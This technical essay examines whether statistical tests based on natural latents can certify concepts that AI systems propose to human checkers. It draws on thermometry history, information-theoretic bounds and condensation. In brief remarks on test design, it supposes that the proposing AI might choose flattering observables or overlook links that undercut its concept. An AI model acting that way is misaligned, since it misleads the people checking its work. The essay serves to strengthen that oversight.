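None of this affected the main results of Wentworth and Lorell's paper. They posted it in September 2025, between the announcement of the first proof and the discovery of its flaw, but they had used the strict definition of redundancy throughout. "Mediator Determines Redund", its three corollaries, the translatability theorem and the condition for exact natural latents all follow directly from that definition. Neither these results nor the calculation for Carol's coin uses resampling.

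The flaw affected Wentworth and Lorell's claim that any system with a good stochastic natural latent also has a good deterministic one. When they wrote the paper, they believed this let them state their theorems for the cleaner, stricter deterministic definition without excluding interesting cases. For almost a year after the flaw came to light, the claim was only a conjecture with good numerical support. It is now a theorem, but its constant of 96 means that a system could still have a fairly good stochastic natural latent and no useful deterministic one. A checker who wants the translation guarantee must therefore test the proposed concept against the deterministic conditions.

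## What does a pass tell a person who does not understand the concept?

The translatability theorem can be applied to checking by putting the AI system in Alice's place and the human checker in Bob's. The AI system proposes a latent Λ, and the checker calculates that it is natural to within a small error. If they agree on the probabilities of the observables, and the checker's own latent mediates between those observables, then her latent determines Λ, even if she does not know what Λ means.

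### What the checker gains

Suppose X1 and X2 are a language model's answers to two large batches of questions, and the probabilities cover many different models. An AI system has sorted the models into four unnamed types. If the sorting passes, the checker can work out a model's type from either batch, which is just what the redundancy condition requires. She can then find a model's type in January and again in June, notice that it has gone from type 2 to type 3, and ask what changed in training, without knowing what type 3 is.

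She also knows that the types are not an accident of one network's internals, because they are a natural latent, and every latent that fully explains the connection between the two batches contains it. A pattern in a network's activations, by contrast, may exist only because of the random numbers that training started from, and another network that makes the same predictions might contain nothing like it.

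In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Alice explains a list of numbers as rolls of a biased die, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a complicated neural network. The bias is roughly a natural latent between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. If a researcher finds activations in the network that mediate between the two sets of numbers, those activations must encode the bias, perhaps along with other things. If the researcher can estimate some activations from either set alone, they contain nothing beyond the bias, and perhaps less, such as only how often the die lands on 1 or 2. Activations with both properties encode exactly the bias, though perhaps in a different form.

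That example comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, where a researcher starts with a person's concept and looks for it in the machine. Checking a concept proposed by an AI system uses the same mathematics, but the concept has to get from the machine to a person, and it is the person who must have a latent that mediates.

A second AI system that finds a natural latent over the same two batches has found the same four types, although it may number them differently. If every error in both latents is 0.02 bits, someone who knows one latent has at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.06 bits of uncertainty about the other, and can guess it while being wrong at most 3% of the time.

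The theorem guarantees this agreement, so a checker who already trusts both passes learns little from it. Comparing the latents is more useful when she doubts the calculations. If two AI systems report natural latents over the same observables and the latents don't match to within the bound, at least one calculation is wrong. Agreement without a pass is weaker evidence, because two similar networks can share a bias.

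In their discussion section, Wentworth and Lorell warn against applying any of this directly to language models, and they consider doing so a sign of deep confusion about both natural abstractions and language. The checker can avoid part of this problem because she tests a proposed variable against data, so she does not have to assume that the AI system reasons like an ideal Bayesian agent or that Λ corresponds to anything inside it. She still has to assume that her own model gives the observables the same probabilities she used in the test.

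### A translation can exist without anyone having it

The theorem guarantees that some function turns the checker's latent into Λ, but does not supply the function. Entropy measures what someone could work out with unlimited time, so a pass puts no limit on how hard the function is to compute.

For example, suppose X1 and X2 each contain the same very large number, the product of two secret primes, along with unrelated noise. The number is an exact natural latent, and so is the pair of primes, because only one pair has that product. A person who thinks in terms of the number therefore has a latent that determines the primes with zero uncertainty, but if the number is large enough, nobody knows a practical way to find them. If an AI system gives her the primes, she can quickly confirm the answer by multiplying them, so she may be able to check a translation that she could never have found.

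When the AI system's rule for reading Λ from X1 takes little compute to run, the checker has a general method for the translation. She takes a value of her own latent, generates a typical X1 that goes with it, and applies the rule. If the conditions hold exactly, the rule gives the same answer for every X1 she could generate from that value. By repeating this for each value, she can build a table that converts her terms into type numbers, but she still won't know why the table looks as it does or what to expect from a model of type 3. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible "in principle", and they leave the agents the hard work of discovering which words refer to which latents.

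The guarantee also depends on what counts as the checker's latent. The raw data always qualify, as in the proof of the converse, and that weakens the conclusion. A person with no relevant concepts can take X1 as her latent, and the theorem then guarantees that X1 determines Λ, which she already knew from the redundancy condition. Similarly, someone who has the position and velocity of every molecule in a chunk of gas can "express" its temperature, even if she has never thought of temperature. So "expressible in your terms" may mean no more than "computable from your data". To get more from the theorem, the checker needs a latent that is much smaller than the data and still mediates.

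### New concepts have the weakest guarantee

The checker is least likely to have such a latent when the concept is new. Write ΛH for the concepts that people already have. The bound behind the theorem is then

H(Λ | ΛH) ≤ I(X1; X2 | ΛH) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2).

The left side measures how much of the proposed concept human concepts leave undetermined, which is a reasonable measure of its novelty. The first term on the right measures how much of the connection between the observables human concepts leave unexplained. The other two terms are the redundancy errors, which are small for any concept that passes. So a concept that passes can contain a lot of new information only if human concepts leave at least nearly that much of the connection unexplained.

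The card game, in which a dealer draws two cards of the same colour from two packs, shows both possibilities. Someone who classifies the first card by suit can fully explain the connection between the cards. If an AI system proposes colour to her, she can immediately translate it into a new grouping of suits she can already tell apart, with hearts and diamonds in one group and clubs and spades in the other. Someone who classifies the first card only as a face card or a number card leaves the entire 1 bit of connection unexplained. Colour is new to her, and she cannot derive it from her concept. The bound is then 1 bit, which is the total uncertainty about a card's colour, so it guarantees nothing.

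This is a problem for the proposal, because the concepts that people most want from AI systems may be the ones that their own concepts do not determine. A pass does not guarantee that such concepts can be translated into existing human terms, beyond the trivial translation from raw data. The inequality is still useful, because a checker can calculate I(X1; X2 | ΛH) for her existing concepts before any AI system proposes a new one. If the result is close to zero, a new concept that passes can only regroup what she already has, but if it is large, her concepts are missing something.

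The guarantee also covers only the parts of the world that both agents predict in the same way. A commenter on *Why Care About Natural Latents?* pointed out that AI systems can learn from variables of little use to humans. The reply was that the two agents may learn from different sources and disagree about everything else, as long as they agree about the observables X1 and X2. Another commenter, on Wentworth and Lorell's paper, drew the hopeful conclusion that a superintelligence's concepts and people's should roughly translate wherever it predicts only slightly better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell agreed that this would follow if the theorem tolerated small disagreements about the observables, but in its standard form it does not always tolerate them.

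Wentworth and Lorell's paper contains a reply to the problem of novelty, although they present it as an answer to the question of when scientific concepts survive a change of theory. Suppose an old theory correctly predicts two parts of the world, and a later theory introduces latents that explain all the interactions between them. A concept that was natural over those two parts must then be a function of the later theory's latents. They suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their work is likely to carry forward into future paradigms. They have in mind the way general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

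When the argument is applied to a strange concept from an AI system, a future scientist takes Bob's place. The checker may not be able to express the concept today, but anyone who someday explains the connection completely will be able to. This is better than a promise of translation from raw data, since a future theory would presumably be far more compact than the data. But the result depends on exact agreement between predictions, and new theories usually replace old ones because they predict better, which violates that assumption. The checker also doesn't learn when the explanation will arrive, and gets no help using the concept in the meantime.

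### Thermometers before temperature

In the 1840s, physicists had to rely on temperature, a quantity they could measure well but did not understand. In *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* (1848), William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, considered the practice of thermometry as good as anyone could wish but its theory far from satisfactory. He was relying on the measurements of Victor Regnault, a French experimentalist whose method is a central case in Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

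NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, describes three thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water, each marked 0° at the freezing point of water and 100° at its boiling point. When the mercury thermometer reads 50°, the alcohol one reads 44° and the water one reads 26°. Deciding which is right requires knowing how each liquid expands as the temperature rises, and learning that requires a thermometer that is already trustworthy.

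In 1772, Jean-André De Luc tried to get around this by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When the calculated temperature was 40°, halfway up his 80-degree scale, the mercury thermometer read 38.6°, the alcohol one 33.7° and the water one 19.2°, so he chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree of warming. John Dalton, who had a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption and therefore the test.

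Regnault asked for less. As Granados Mateo (2026), in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, explains, he did not try to prove that any thermometer showed the true temperature. He asked whether thermometers of one type still agreed with each other when he varied how he made them. Chang calls this comparability. Regnault tried mercury in several kinds of glass and air at several densities, and he also compared air with other gases. These are the largest gaps between pairs of readings, with the hydrogen figures from an early twentieth-century handbook, *High Temperatures*:

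| Thermometers compared | Readings (°C) | Gap (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal and in ordinary glass | 360.50 and 354.00 | 6.50 |
| Air at two densities | 339.68 and 339.39 | 0.29 |
| Air and hydrogen | 325.40 and 325.21 | 0.19 |
| Air and sulphur dioxide | 320.68 and 317.73 | 2.95 |

Regnault concluded that only air could be trusted above 100°. The agreement was not guaranteed, since mercury failed the test and sulphur dioxide did not match air. Thomson attributed failures like sulphur dioxide's to the gas being close to condensing. The result also did not depend on a theory of heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace had argued for air thermometers in 1821 from the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. Physicists later abandoned that theory, but this did not affect Regnault's readings.

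The test did assume that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. Chang calls this the principle of single value. It implies that two instruments that disagree can't both be right, though they could both be wrong even if they agreed. Comparability is therefore necessary for a true thermometer but not sufficient.

### What the agreement left open

Regnault's test resembles the redundancy condition but is stricter in requiring thermometers to agree without conversion tables. Redundancy requires f1(X1) = f2(X2) and lets the two functions differ. If each mercury thermometer's readings are repeatable, a conversion table for its glass recovers the temperature, so the thermometers can satisfy redundancy despite the 6.5° gap. But Regnault's test had no equivalent of mediation, so it could not show whether temperature accounted for everything the instruments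 had in common.

The thermometer test was also not guaranteed to give a clear result. Two types of thermometer might both have passed and still disagreed, or no type might have passed. Two natural latents over the same observables cannot disagree in this way, but a natural latent may not exist.

The agreement Regnault found between gas thermometers could not settle the scale, because they would still agree if all the gases stretched its upper end in the same way. Thomson therefore regarded the air scale as "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference", good enough for practical work. He proposed another scale, based on Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which a unit of heat does the same amount of work in falling one degree, at any temperature. The two scales coincide at 0° and 100° but are very different elsewhere. For example, −273° on the air scale is infinitely far down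 on Thomson's.

But anyone who knows a temperature on one of these scales can convert it to the other, so the two carry exactly the same information and the natural latent conditions cannot distinguish between them. The conditions fix even less than Regnault did, because any relabelling that keeps distinct values distinct leaves every error unchanged, even if it scrambles their order. For the checker with four types of model, a pass does not show that type 3 has more of anything than type 2, or that it lies between types 2 and 4. If an AI system presents its latent as a scale, the scale needs a separate justification.

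A test can also show agreement only to within its precision. Regnault put his experimental error at about 0.2° and treated the differences between air and gases such as hydrogen as error. *High Temperatures* reports that Pierre Chappuis made much more precise measurements later in the century and found that some of the differences were real. Between 0° and 100°, nitrogen differed from hydrogen by about 0.01° and from carbon dioxide by up to 0.06°, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures had to choose one gas, hydrogen, as its standard. Likewise, two latents that match to within 0.06 bits on average may still differ in rare cases, and a checker who cares about those cases can't rely on the average.

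Agreement between instruments is stronger evidence when the instruments work differently. Air thermometers all contain air, so they could share an error that varying the density would not reveal. Claude Pouillet had used more varied instruments in 1837, when he measured the temperature of a very cold paste of solid carbon dioxide. He had calibrated an electrical thermometer against an air thermometer, and it put the freezing point of mercury at −40.5°. According to NYU's notes, six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of that figure. These instruments relied on the expansion of a gas, the expansion of a liquid and an electric current, which are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. Copies of one AI model are more likely to share errors because they share their training, so a checker who uses a second system to confirm a calculation should choose one that was trained differently.

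Regnault's choice of air turned out well, but he could not have shown this himself. Thomson revised his absolute scale after James Joule's work on energy, and their joint experiments then connected the revised scale to real gas thermometers. Evidence in *High Temperatures* indicates that a thermometer filled with any permanent (hard to liquefy) gas stays within 1° of the thermodynamic scale even at 1000°. So the quantity Regnault measured carried over into a theory that did not yet exist, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument gives reason to hope. That theory also supplied the scale, which agreement between instruments had left open.

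## How would the test be run, and can its result be certified?

The bounds so far assume the errors are known. In practice, a checker has to estimate them from a finite number of samples, from which it can prove much more about redundancy than about mediation.

### The steps, and who decides at each one

Suppose an AI system offers a concept that nobody understands. The test could go like this:

1. The AI system hands over the concept as a program that reads data and returns a value of Λ. Any rule for producing Λ from the observables defines a latent, so the program can be a neural network that nobody can interpret. The checker only has to run it, and she should keep a fixed copy so that nobody can change it after seeing the samples.
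2. The checker chooses the observables. She has to know what the measurements mean, but not what Λ means. If she lets the AI system choose, it could pick observables that flatter its concept.
3. She decides where the samples come from. The errors are averages over a distribution, so a concept that passes on one company's language models may fail on another's. This decision takes knowledge of the field, but again no knowledge of Λ.
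4. She estimates the two errors. This is a job for a statistician or a program, and the AI system can help with part of it.
5. She compares the errors with limits that she set in advance. If she allows 0.1 bits of uncertainty about Λ, the best guess may be wrong up to 5% of the time.

Only the last step is doubtful. A 5% error rate may be harmless or disastrous depending on which cases go wrong, and someone who doesn't understand the concept may be unable to tell which it is.

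### A good predictor certifies redundancy

In the Carol's coin example, the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An AI system supplies a program that reads a batch of 1,000 flips and returns 0 or 1. The program computes the median, but the checker doesn't know this. Λ is the program's output on the first batch, X1, so the checker only needs to know how much uncertainty about Λ remains given the second batch, X2.

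She can bound this with any predictor that looks at X2 and assigns a probability q to each value of Λ. The predictor's cross-entropy is its average penalty in bits when it pays −log₂ q for the value that occurs, and

average of −log₂ q(Λ | X2) ≥ H(Λ | X2).

The two sides differ by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative, so a poor predictor loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

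The simplest predictor runs the program on the second batch and bets that the first output was the same. To see how often it wins, note that the share of heads in 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5/√1000 ≈ 0.0158. If the bias is z standard deviations above one half, each batch has a majority of heads with probability Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two outputs then differ with probability 2Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)). Averaged over all biases, this gives

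σ ∫ 2Φ(z)(1 − Φ(z)) dz = 2σ/√π ≈ 0.018.

The outputs disagree in 1.8% of cases. A predictor that assigns 98.2% probability to "the same" has a log loss of 0.026 bits when it is right and 5.8 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.13 bits. The checker can measure all this without looking inside the program.

A better predictor counts the heads in the second batch, because a narrow majority there is a weaker clue than a large one. Sampling noise now enters twice, once from each batch, which multiplies the standard deviation by √2. With h(p) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is

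H(Λ | X2) ≈ √2 σ ∫ h(Φ(z)) dz ≈ 1.414 × 0.0158 × 2.61 ≈ 0.058 bits.

This agrees with the exact figure from Wentworth and Lorell.

The checker also has to allow for luck in her samples. A standard guarantee covers this, as McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, explain. If the predictor never pays more than F bits, then with probability 1 − δ its average penalty on N samples is within

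F · √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

of the true cross-entropy. For the simple predictor, F is 5.8 bits. At 99% confidence, 10,000 pairs of batches leave a margin of 0.095 bits, and a million pairs reduce it to 0.0095. With a million pairs she can therefore expect to certify a redundancy error below 0.14 bits, provided that she fixed the predictor before drawing the samples.

The AI system can also supply the predictor. She doesn't have to trust the predictor or know how it works, because she scores it on held-out samples. A more capable AI system can give her a tighter bound.

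### Mediation requires that no predictor can find a link

The mediation error is also a matter of prediction:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = H(X2 | Λ) − H(X2 | X1, Λ).

This is how much X1 would improve a perfect predictor of X2 that already has Λ. To certify a pass, the checker must show that this gain is small, which requires an upper bound on the first entropy and a lower bound on the second, because the second is subtracted. A predictor gives her the upper bound. For the lower bound, she must show that nobody could predict X2 from X1 and Λ beyond a certain accuracy, and no single predictor can show that. If her predictor is too weak to detect a link, the estimated gain will be close to zero and a bad concept will seem to pass.

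A failure is much easier to demonstrate, and the median fails clearly. The order of the flips says nothing about the bias, so only the head counts matter. Before anyone sees the first batch, the number of heads in the second is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, which is log₂ 1,001 ≈ 9.97 bits of uncertainty. Suppose that a fraction r of the first batch is heads. The count in the second batch is then roughly normal with variance 2,000r(1 − r), and its entropy is

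½ log₂(2πe × 2,000 r(1 − r)).

Averaged over r, this comes to 6.09 bits, so the two batches share 9.97 − 6.09 = 3.88 bits. The program's output has about 1 bit of entropy, of which 0.058 bits remain after seeing the second batch, so it accounts for only 0.94 of the shared bits. Because Λ is a function of X1, the rest is the mediation error:

I(X1; X2 | Λ) = I(X1; X2) − I(Λ; X2) ≈ 3.88 − 0.94 = 2.94 bits.

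The checker would notice this without knowing what the program does. Among pairs of batches for which it returned 1, the two head counts still have a correlation of about 0.99. The same arithmetic gives the errors, in bits, for other programs that an AI system might have handed over:

| What the program returns | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by X1 | Uncertainty left by X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
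| The same value every time | 3.9 | 0 | 0 |
| The median of the first batch | 2.9 | 0 | 0.06 |
| The share of heads in the first batch, in ten equal bands | 1.0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| The exact number of heads in the first batch | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| The number of heads in both batches together | 5.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The last program gives the best estimate of the bias, yet it is the worst natural latent of the five. Subtracting the first batch's count from the total gives the exact count in the second, so the program creates a link between the batches instead of explaining one. Its error comes from the last digits of the count, which carry almost no information about the coin. None of the five would pass if the checker allowed 0.1 bits for each error.

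A certificate of redundancy is useful even without a certificate of mediation, because "Mediator Determines Redund" applies to any latent that satisfies redundancy. Anyone who thinks in terms of the bias can therefore translate the median, even though the median explains less than a quarter of what the batches share. Without mediation, the checker cannot be sure that the concept is complete or that a second AI system would arrive at the same one.

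### Two theorems about what samples can prove

McAllester and Stratos proved that the missing lower bound cannot practically be obtained when the observables are complicated. If a method uses N samples to produce a lower bound on entropy that holds with high confidence for any distribution, that bound will almost never exceed about 2 ln N + 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They proved the same limit for lower bounds on mutual information.

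Suppose a distribution has a vast number of rare outcomes. The proof replaces these with far fewer outcomes, a few dozen times N², all equally likely. A sample of size N will almost never contain the same rare outcome twice under either distribution, so samples from the two look alike, but the second distribution has an entropy of at most about 2 ln N + 5 nats. A method that is reliable for every distribution has to allow for the possibility that the sample came from the second one.

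For a million samples, the limit is about 47 bits. A batch of 1,000 flips has far more entropy than that, because even someone who knows the bias can't predict the order of heads and tails. Once the bias is known, an average of 721 bits remain across the possible biases. To certify that the bias mediates without assuming anything about the flips, the checker would need a lower bound close to 721 bits, which would take at least 10¹⁰⁷ samples.

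Encryption shows why this caution is needed. Suppose the first batch is 1,000 flips of a fair coin and the second is the same flips in encrypted form. Without the key, nobody can find a link between the batches, so even a constant latent seems to mediate. With the key, one can predict all 1,000 flips from the second batch, so the constant latent's true mediation error is 1,000 bits. McAllester and Stratos point out that some model beyond current ones might predict the data far better, and they compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence". Someone checking a concept from a very capable AI system has little reason to assume that no such model exists.

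The second theorem concerns complicated latents. It comes from *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018), a paper on tests of whether two variables are independent given a third. Suppose the checker wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting a latent that truly mediates. If the latent can take a continuous range of values and she assumes nothing else about it, her test will also have at most a 5% chance of rejecting any given latent that fails to mediate, however many samples she uses. She could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting one concept in twenty at random.

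*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the difficulty. C is a random number, and A and B are each made by adding separate noise to its thirtieth decimal digit. A and B will look strongly related, and C will look irrelevant to both. But C contains the digit, and once the digit is known, A and B have nothing more in common. C is therefore a perfect mediator, and a test that doesn't use the thirtieth digit will wrongly reject it.

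Shah and Peters show that this trick works against any test. They start with variables that are dependent given the latent and write a copy of X1 into the latent's far digits, which changes its value by a negligible amount. The altered latent mediates, but the test's input is almost the same as before, so the test either accepts both versions of the latent or wrongly rejects the altered one.

The theorem still applies if the test allows a small error ε, because a test that must accept every latent with an error of up to ε must also accept every latent with no error.

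### Assumptions that restore a usable test

The simplest remedy is to require a program with few possible outputs. Shah and Peters note that their theorem requires a continuous latent. If Λ is 0 or 1, the checker can split the samples into two groups and look for a link within each. She shuffles the second batches within a group many times and checks whether the link is stronger in the real pairing than in the shuffled ones. This controls the false alarm rate exactly. She gives up little by requiring few outputs, since strict redundancy already rules out hidden digits that one observable can't determine.

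But this only avoids the theorem about latents. The observables can still be linked in a way that every statistic she thinks to compute would miss. To certify a small mediation error, she can also simplify the observables until they have few enough values to fill in the whole probability table by counting. The certificate then covers only the simplified observables. Simplifying can hide a link between the originals, as when someone keeps the head counts of the encrypted batches and throws away the order. Simplifying also makes redundancy harder to satisfy, because each observable then carries less information about Λ.

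When the latent has to be continuous, Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure. For numerical observables, the checker fits one regression that predicts X1 from Λ and another that predicts X2 from Λ. For each sample she multiplies the two prediction errors together to get a number R, and then computes

T = √n × (average of R) / (standard deviation of R),

where n is the number of samples. If Λ mediates, T behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so a value beyond about 2 in either direction is suspicious. On the head counts in the median example, 100 pairs of batches would give a T of about 11.

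The regressions need to be only moderately accurate. The product of their mean squared errors must shrink faster than 1/n as the sample size n grows, which many ordinary regression methods achieve when the relationships are reasonably smooth. Choosing a suitable regression takes some knowledge of the data, but statisticians have much more practice at this than at guessing a whole joint distribution.

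The measure misses links that do not show up as an average covariance. If X1 and X2 rise together for half the values of Λ and move in opposite directions for the other half, the effects can cancel. Tests that look for any dependence between the prediction errors can instead raise false alarms. For example, if Λ sets how noisy both measurements are but not their averages, large errors occur together, and such a test detects a dependence even though Λ mediates perfectly.

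A checker is in a much better position if she knows how X1 is distributed for each value of Λ, which statisticians call the model-X setting. She can then generate artificial values of X1 that have the right relationship to Λ but no further link to X2, and compare them with the real values. This setting might suit some concepts about AI systems, since a researcher can often run a model as many times as she needs to collect plenty of cases for each value of Λ.

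He and colleagues trace the difficulty to the same missing knowledge. They study a popular family of tests that use kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are. These tests first estimate what A and B look like on average for each value of C. With the true averages, the test has a guaranteed false-alarm rate at every sample size and, with suitable kernels, detects any fixed link once the sample is large enough. With estimated averages, part of C's influence remains in the data and looks like a direct link between A and B. They also found that a better choice of kernel for C makes the test more sensitive but can increase false alarms.

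False alarms are the safer mistake for someone checking concepts from an AI system, because they lead her to reject good concepts rather than accept bad ones. But if nearly every concept fails, she will be tempted to relax the limit until something passes.

Another option is to estimate the mediation error as well as possible, without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model for each of the two entropies and subtracting one model's cross-entropy from the other's. The result may be too high or too low. In tests on artificial data with a known answer of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2, while the best of six rival methods gave 62. On text, where nobody knows the true answer, it gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for pairs of English and German sentences that translate each other.

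They then shuffled the pairs, which should have made the true mutual information about zero. The estimates were −2.4 bits for the articles and −2.6 bits for the translations, although mutual information can't be negative. Errors of this size are small compared with 120 bits but much larger than a limit of 0.1 bits. If the observables are long answers from a language model, as they might be for a concept in alignment, a checker using these methods couldn't tell an excellent mediator from a mediocre one.

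She could also ask a rival AI system to search for a link that the concept leaves unexplained. If it found one, she could easily verify it by checking that X1 still improves the predictions on fresh samples. Finding nothing wouldn't rule out such a link, since another system or more effort might uncover one. The system that proposed the concept shouldn't do the search, because it may have a reason to overlook what it finds.

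### Finding a latent instead of checking one

A checker might also want to know whether a better concept exists for the same observables. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* describes how to build a candidate from the distribution alone when there are at least three observables. For each observable, the checker draws a new value at random from its distribution given all the others. The complete set of new values, written X′, is the candidate latent.

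For example, given three batches of 500 rolls of a biased die, one can resample the first batch by estimating the bias from the other two and generating 500 new rolls, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. The second and third batches are resampled in the same way. The new batches have nearly the same bias as the old ones, but everything else about them is newly random. If the observables share a natural latent, resampling should preserve it and randomize everything else.

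X′ may not be the best latent, but the post proves a limit on how much better any other latent can be. The proof uses the weaker, stochastic form of redundancy and multiplies the other latent's errors by factors of 9 and 7. So if X′ has large errors, the researcher can conclude that no very good natural latent exists. The later claim about resampling proved false, but it concerned resampling the latent, not the observables. X′ is useless as a concept for people, though. For the die, it consists of 1,500 new rolls, as much data as the researcher started with.

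The post includes a small numerical check. The latent is a single normally distributed number, and the observables are 24 measurements of it, each with half as much random noise as the latent has spread. The check compares the true latent with X′, with errors in bits:

| Condition | True latent | X′ |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Redundancy, from one measurement | 2.139 | 2.131 |
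| Redundancy, from all but one measurement | 0.0304 | 0.0301 |

X′ does about as well as the true latent, but neither does well on the stronger form of redundancy. After a single measurement, the others still add 2.1 bits of information about the latent. By the theorem, no latent for these 24 observables can have all its errors below about 0.13 bits. Grouping the measurements helps, as it did with the coin. With two groups of 12, the true latent's redundancy error falls to ½ log₂(97/49) ≈ 0.49 bits.

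A researcher can look for natural latents by searching a dataset for triples of variables in which each variable mediates between the other two. This works because of a step in the proof, which shows that if three observables share a natural latent, each of them approximately contains it and can replace it as a mediator. The search has to exclude unrelated variables, since they pass trivially. Searching a dataset with 1,000 variables means checking 166 million triples, with three tests of conditional independence for each.

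The triples that matter are also hard to recognise from samples. If each variable mediates exactly between the other two, then

P(X3 | X1, X2) = P(X3 | X1) = P(X3 | X2).

If every combination of X1 and X2 were possible, X3 could not depend on either of them. So in an exact triple with a real link, some combinations never occur, and in an approximate one, some occur very rarely. The search therefore depends on the probabilities of rare combinations, which are the hardest to estimate because samples contain little information about them.

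Nobody appears to have published a run of the natural latent test on real data or on a trained neural network. The existing calculations use invented distributions, such as Carol's coin and the 24 measurements. In the comments on the resampling post, a reader asked how to find the natural latents in Llama, Meta's language model. The reply was that a typical user would first find some signal inside the model by any method, then check whether it satisfies the conditions over some choice of variables. Another reader asked whether that check would rely on samples or on an analysis of the model's internal structure, which might be harder to fool deliberately. The reply was that this is still "a big open question".

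## Would other formal definitions of abstraction make better tests?

The natural latent test applies to one concept at a time, and its hardest step is showing that nothing besides the concept links the observables. Other formal definitions of a good abstraction test for different things. Condensation scores a whole set of concepts together. Closure conditions require a simplified description of a system to predict its own future. Causal abstraction requires a simplified model to predict the effects of interfering with the system. A checker can apply any of these definitions to a concept she does not understand, but what a pass shows depends on the definition.

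### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat introduced condensation in a 2025 paper as a theory of how to divide knowledge into concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, and each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks several questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. An arrangement of notebooks is better when the clerk has less text to carry.

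Differential equations help with questions about both fluids and animal populations, so they belong in a notebook of their own. If the notebooks on fluids and populations each contained a copy, the clerk would fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asked about both. Ordinary compression would pack everything into one dense file, and the clerk would have to fetch all of it for every question. Compression therefore lacks what Demski calls "local relevance" in *Condensation and relevance* (2026), the property that a typical question needs only a small part of the information.

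In the mathematical version, the questions are the observables X1 to Xn and the notebooks are latents. Each latent Y_A has a scope A, which is the set of observables it helps to explain. The latents whose scope includes an observable must together determine that observable. To answer a question about a set S of observables, someone reads every latent whose scope overlaps S. The conditioned score counts the bits this takes:

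score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scope contains A and more),

where the sum runs over the scopes A that overlap S. The score can never be lower than H(X_S), the information in the answer itself. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible S.

Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary condensation*, works through a small example. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic: cat or dog, or hammer or saw. Here are the scores, in bits, for Kirchner's three ways of storing the words, and for a single latent that holds everything:

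| What the latents contain | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word whole | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| The topic once for all three words, plus one private bit per word | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The topic once for words 2 and 3 only, with word 1 whole | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Everything in one latent | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Lowest possible score | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Only the second arrangement is perfect. The third contains the right concept but gives it the wrong scope, so answering a question about words 1 and 2 requires counting the topic twice.

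### How condensation relates to natural latents

The topic in this example is also an exact natural latent, since any one word reveals it and the words are independent once someone knows it. In general, anyone who has a natural latent Λ can build a condensation by giving Λ the widest scope and storing each observable whole at its own scope. For two observables, the scores then exceed their minimum by

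H(Λ | X1) for a question about X1,
I(X1; X2 | Λ) + H(Λ | X1, X2) for a question about both.

These are the redundancy error and the mediation error, plus any uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing both observables. So a good natural latent always gives a good condensation.

Observables can have a perfect condensation without having an exact natural latent, because condensation can handle concepts that apply to only some of the observables. Suppose a second coin decides whether words 2 and 3 are both in italics, while word 1 never is. The topic no longer mediates, because words 2 and 3 still share a typeface once the topic is known. The topic and typeface together do mediate, but nobody can tell the typeface of words 2 and 3 from word 1. The three words therefore have no exact natural latent. They still have a perfect condensation, in which the topic has all three words as its scope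 and the typeface has only words 2 and 3. This is an advantage for judging research concepts, which usually come in families with general ideas above more specific ones.

Condensation also has an agreement theorem. If two people have perfect condensations of the same observables, then one person's latents at a given scope and all wider scopes containing it determine the other person's latents at those scopes, and vice versa. The uniqueness of exact natural latents is a special case at the widest scope, where there are no wider scopes to include.

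The theorem compares whole collections of latents, however, so individual latents may differ. In the typeface example, one person could store whether words 2 and 3 are in italics, and another could store whether they are "matched", meaning either italic animals or roman tools. Anyone who knows the topic can convert one into the other, and both systems have perfect scores. So condensation can't distinguish a plain concept from a contrived one that mixes in higher-level information. A checker who receives "matched" from an AI system has to interpret it together with the concepts above it.

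### When two good condensations only roughly agree

Real data will almost never allow a perfect condensation, and sometimes the best one is far from perfect. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair coin tosses, and let X3 record whether they agree. Any two of these variables are independent, so a latent readable from either of two variables would have to be constant. The only option left is to store each variable whole. A question about all three then takes 3 bits, although the answer contains only 2 because any two variables determine the third. Demski traces such cases to a quantity called interaction information, which can be negative.

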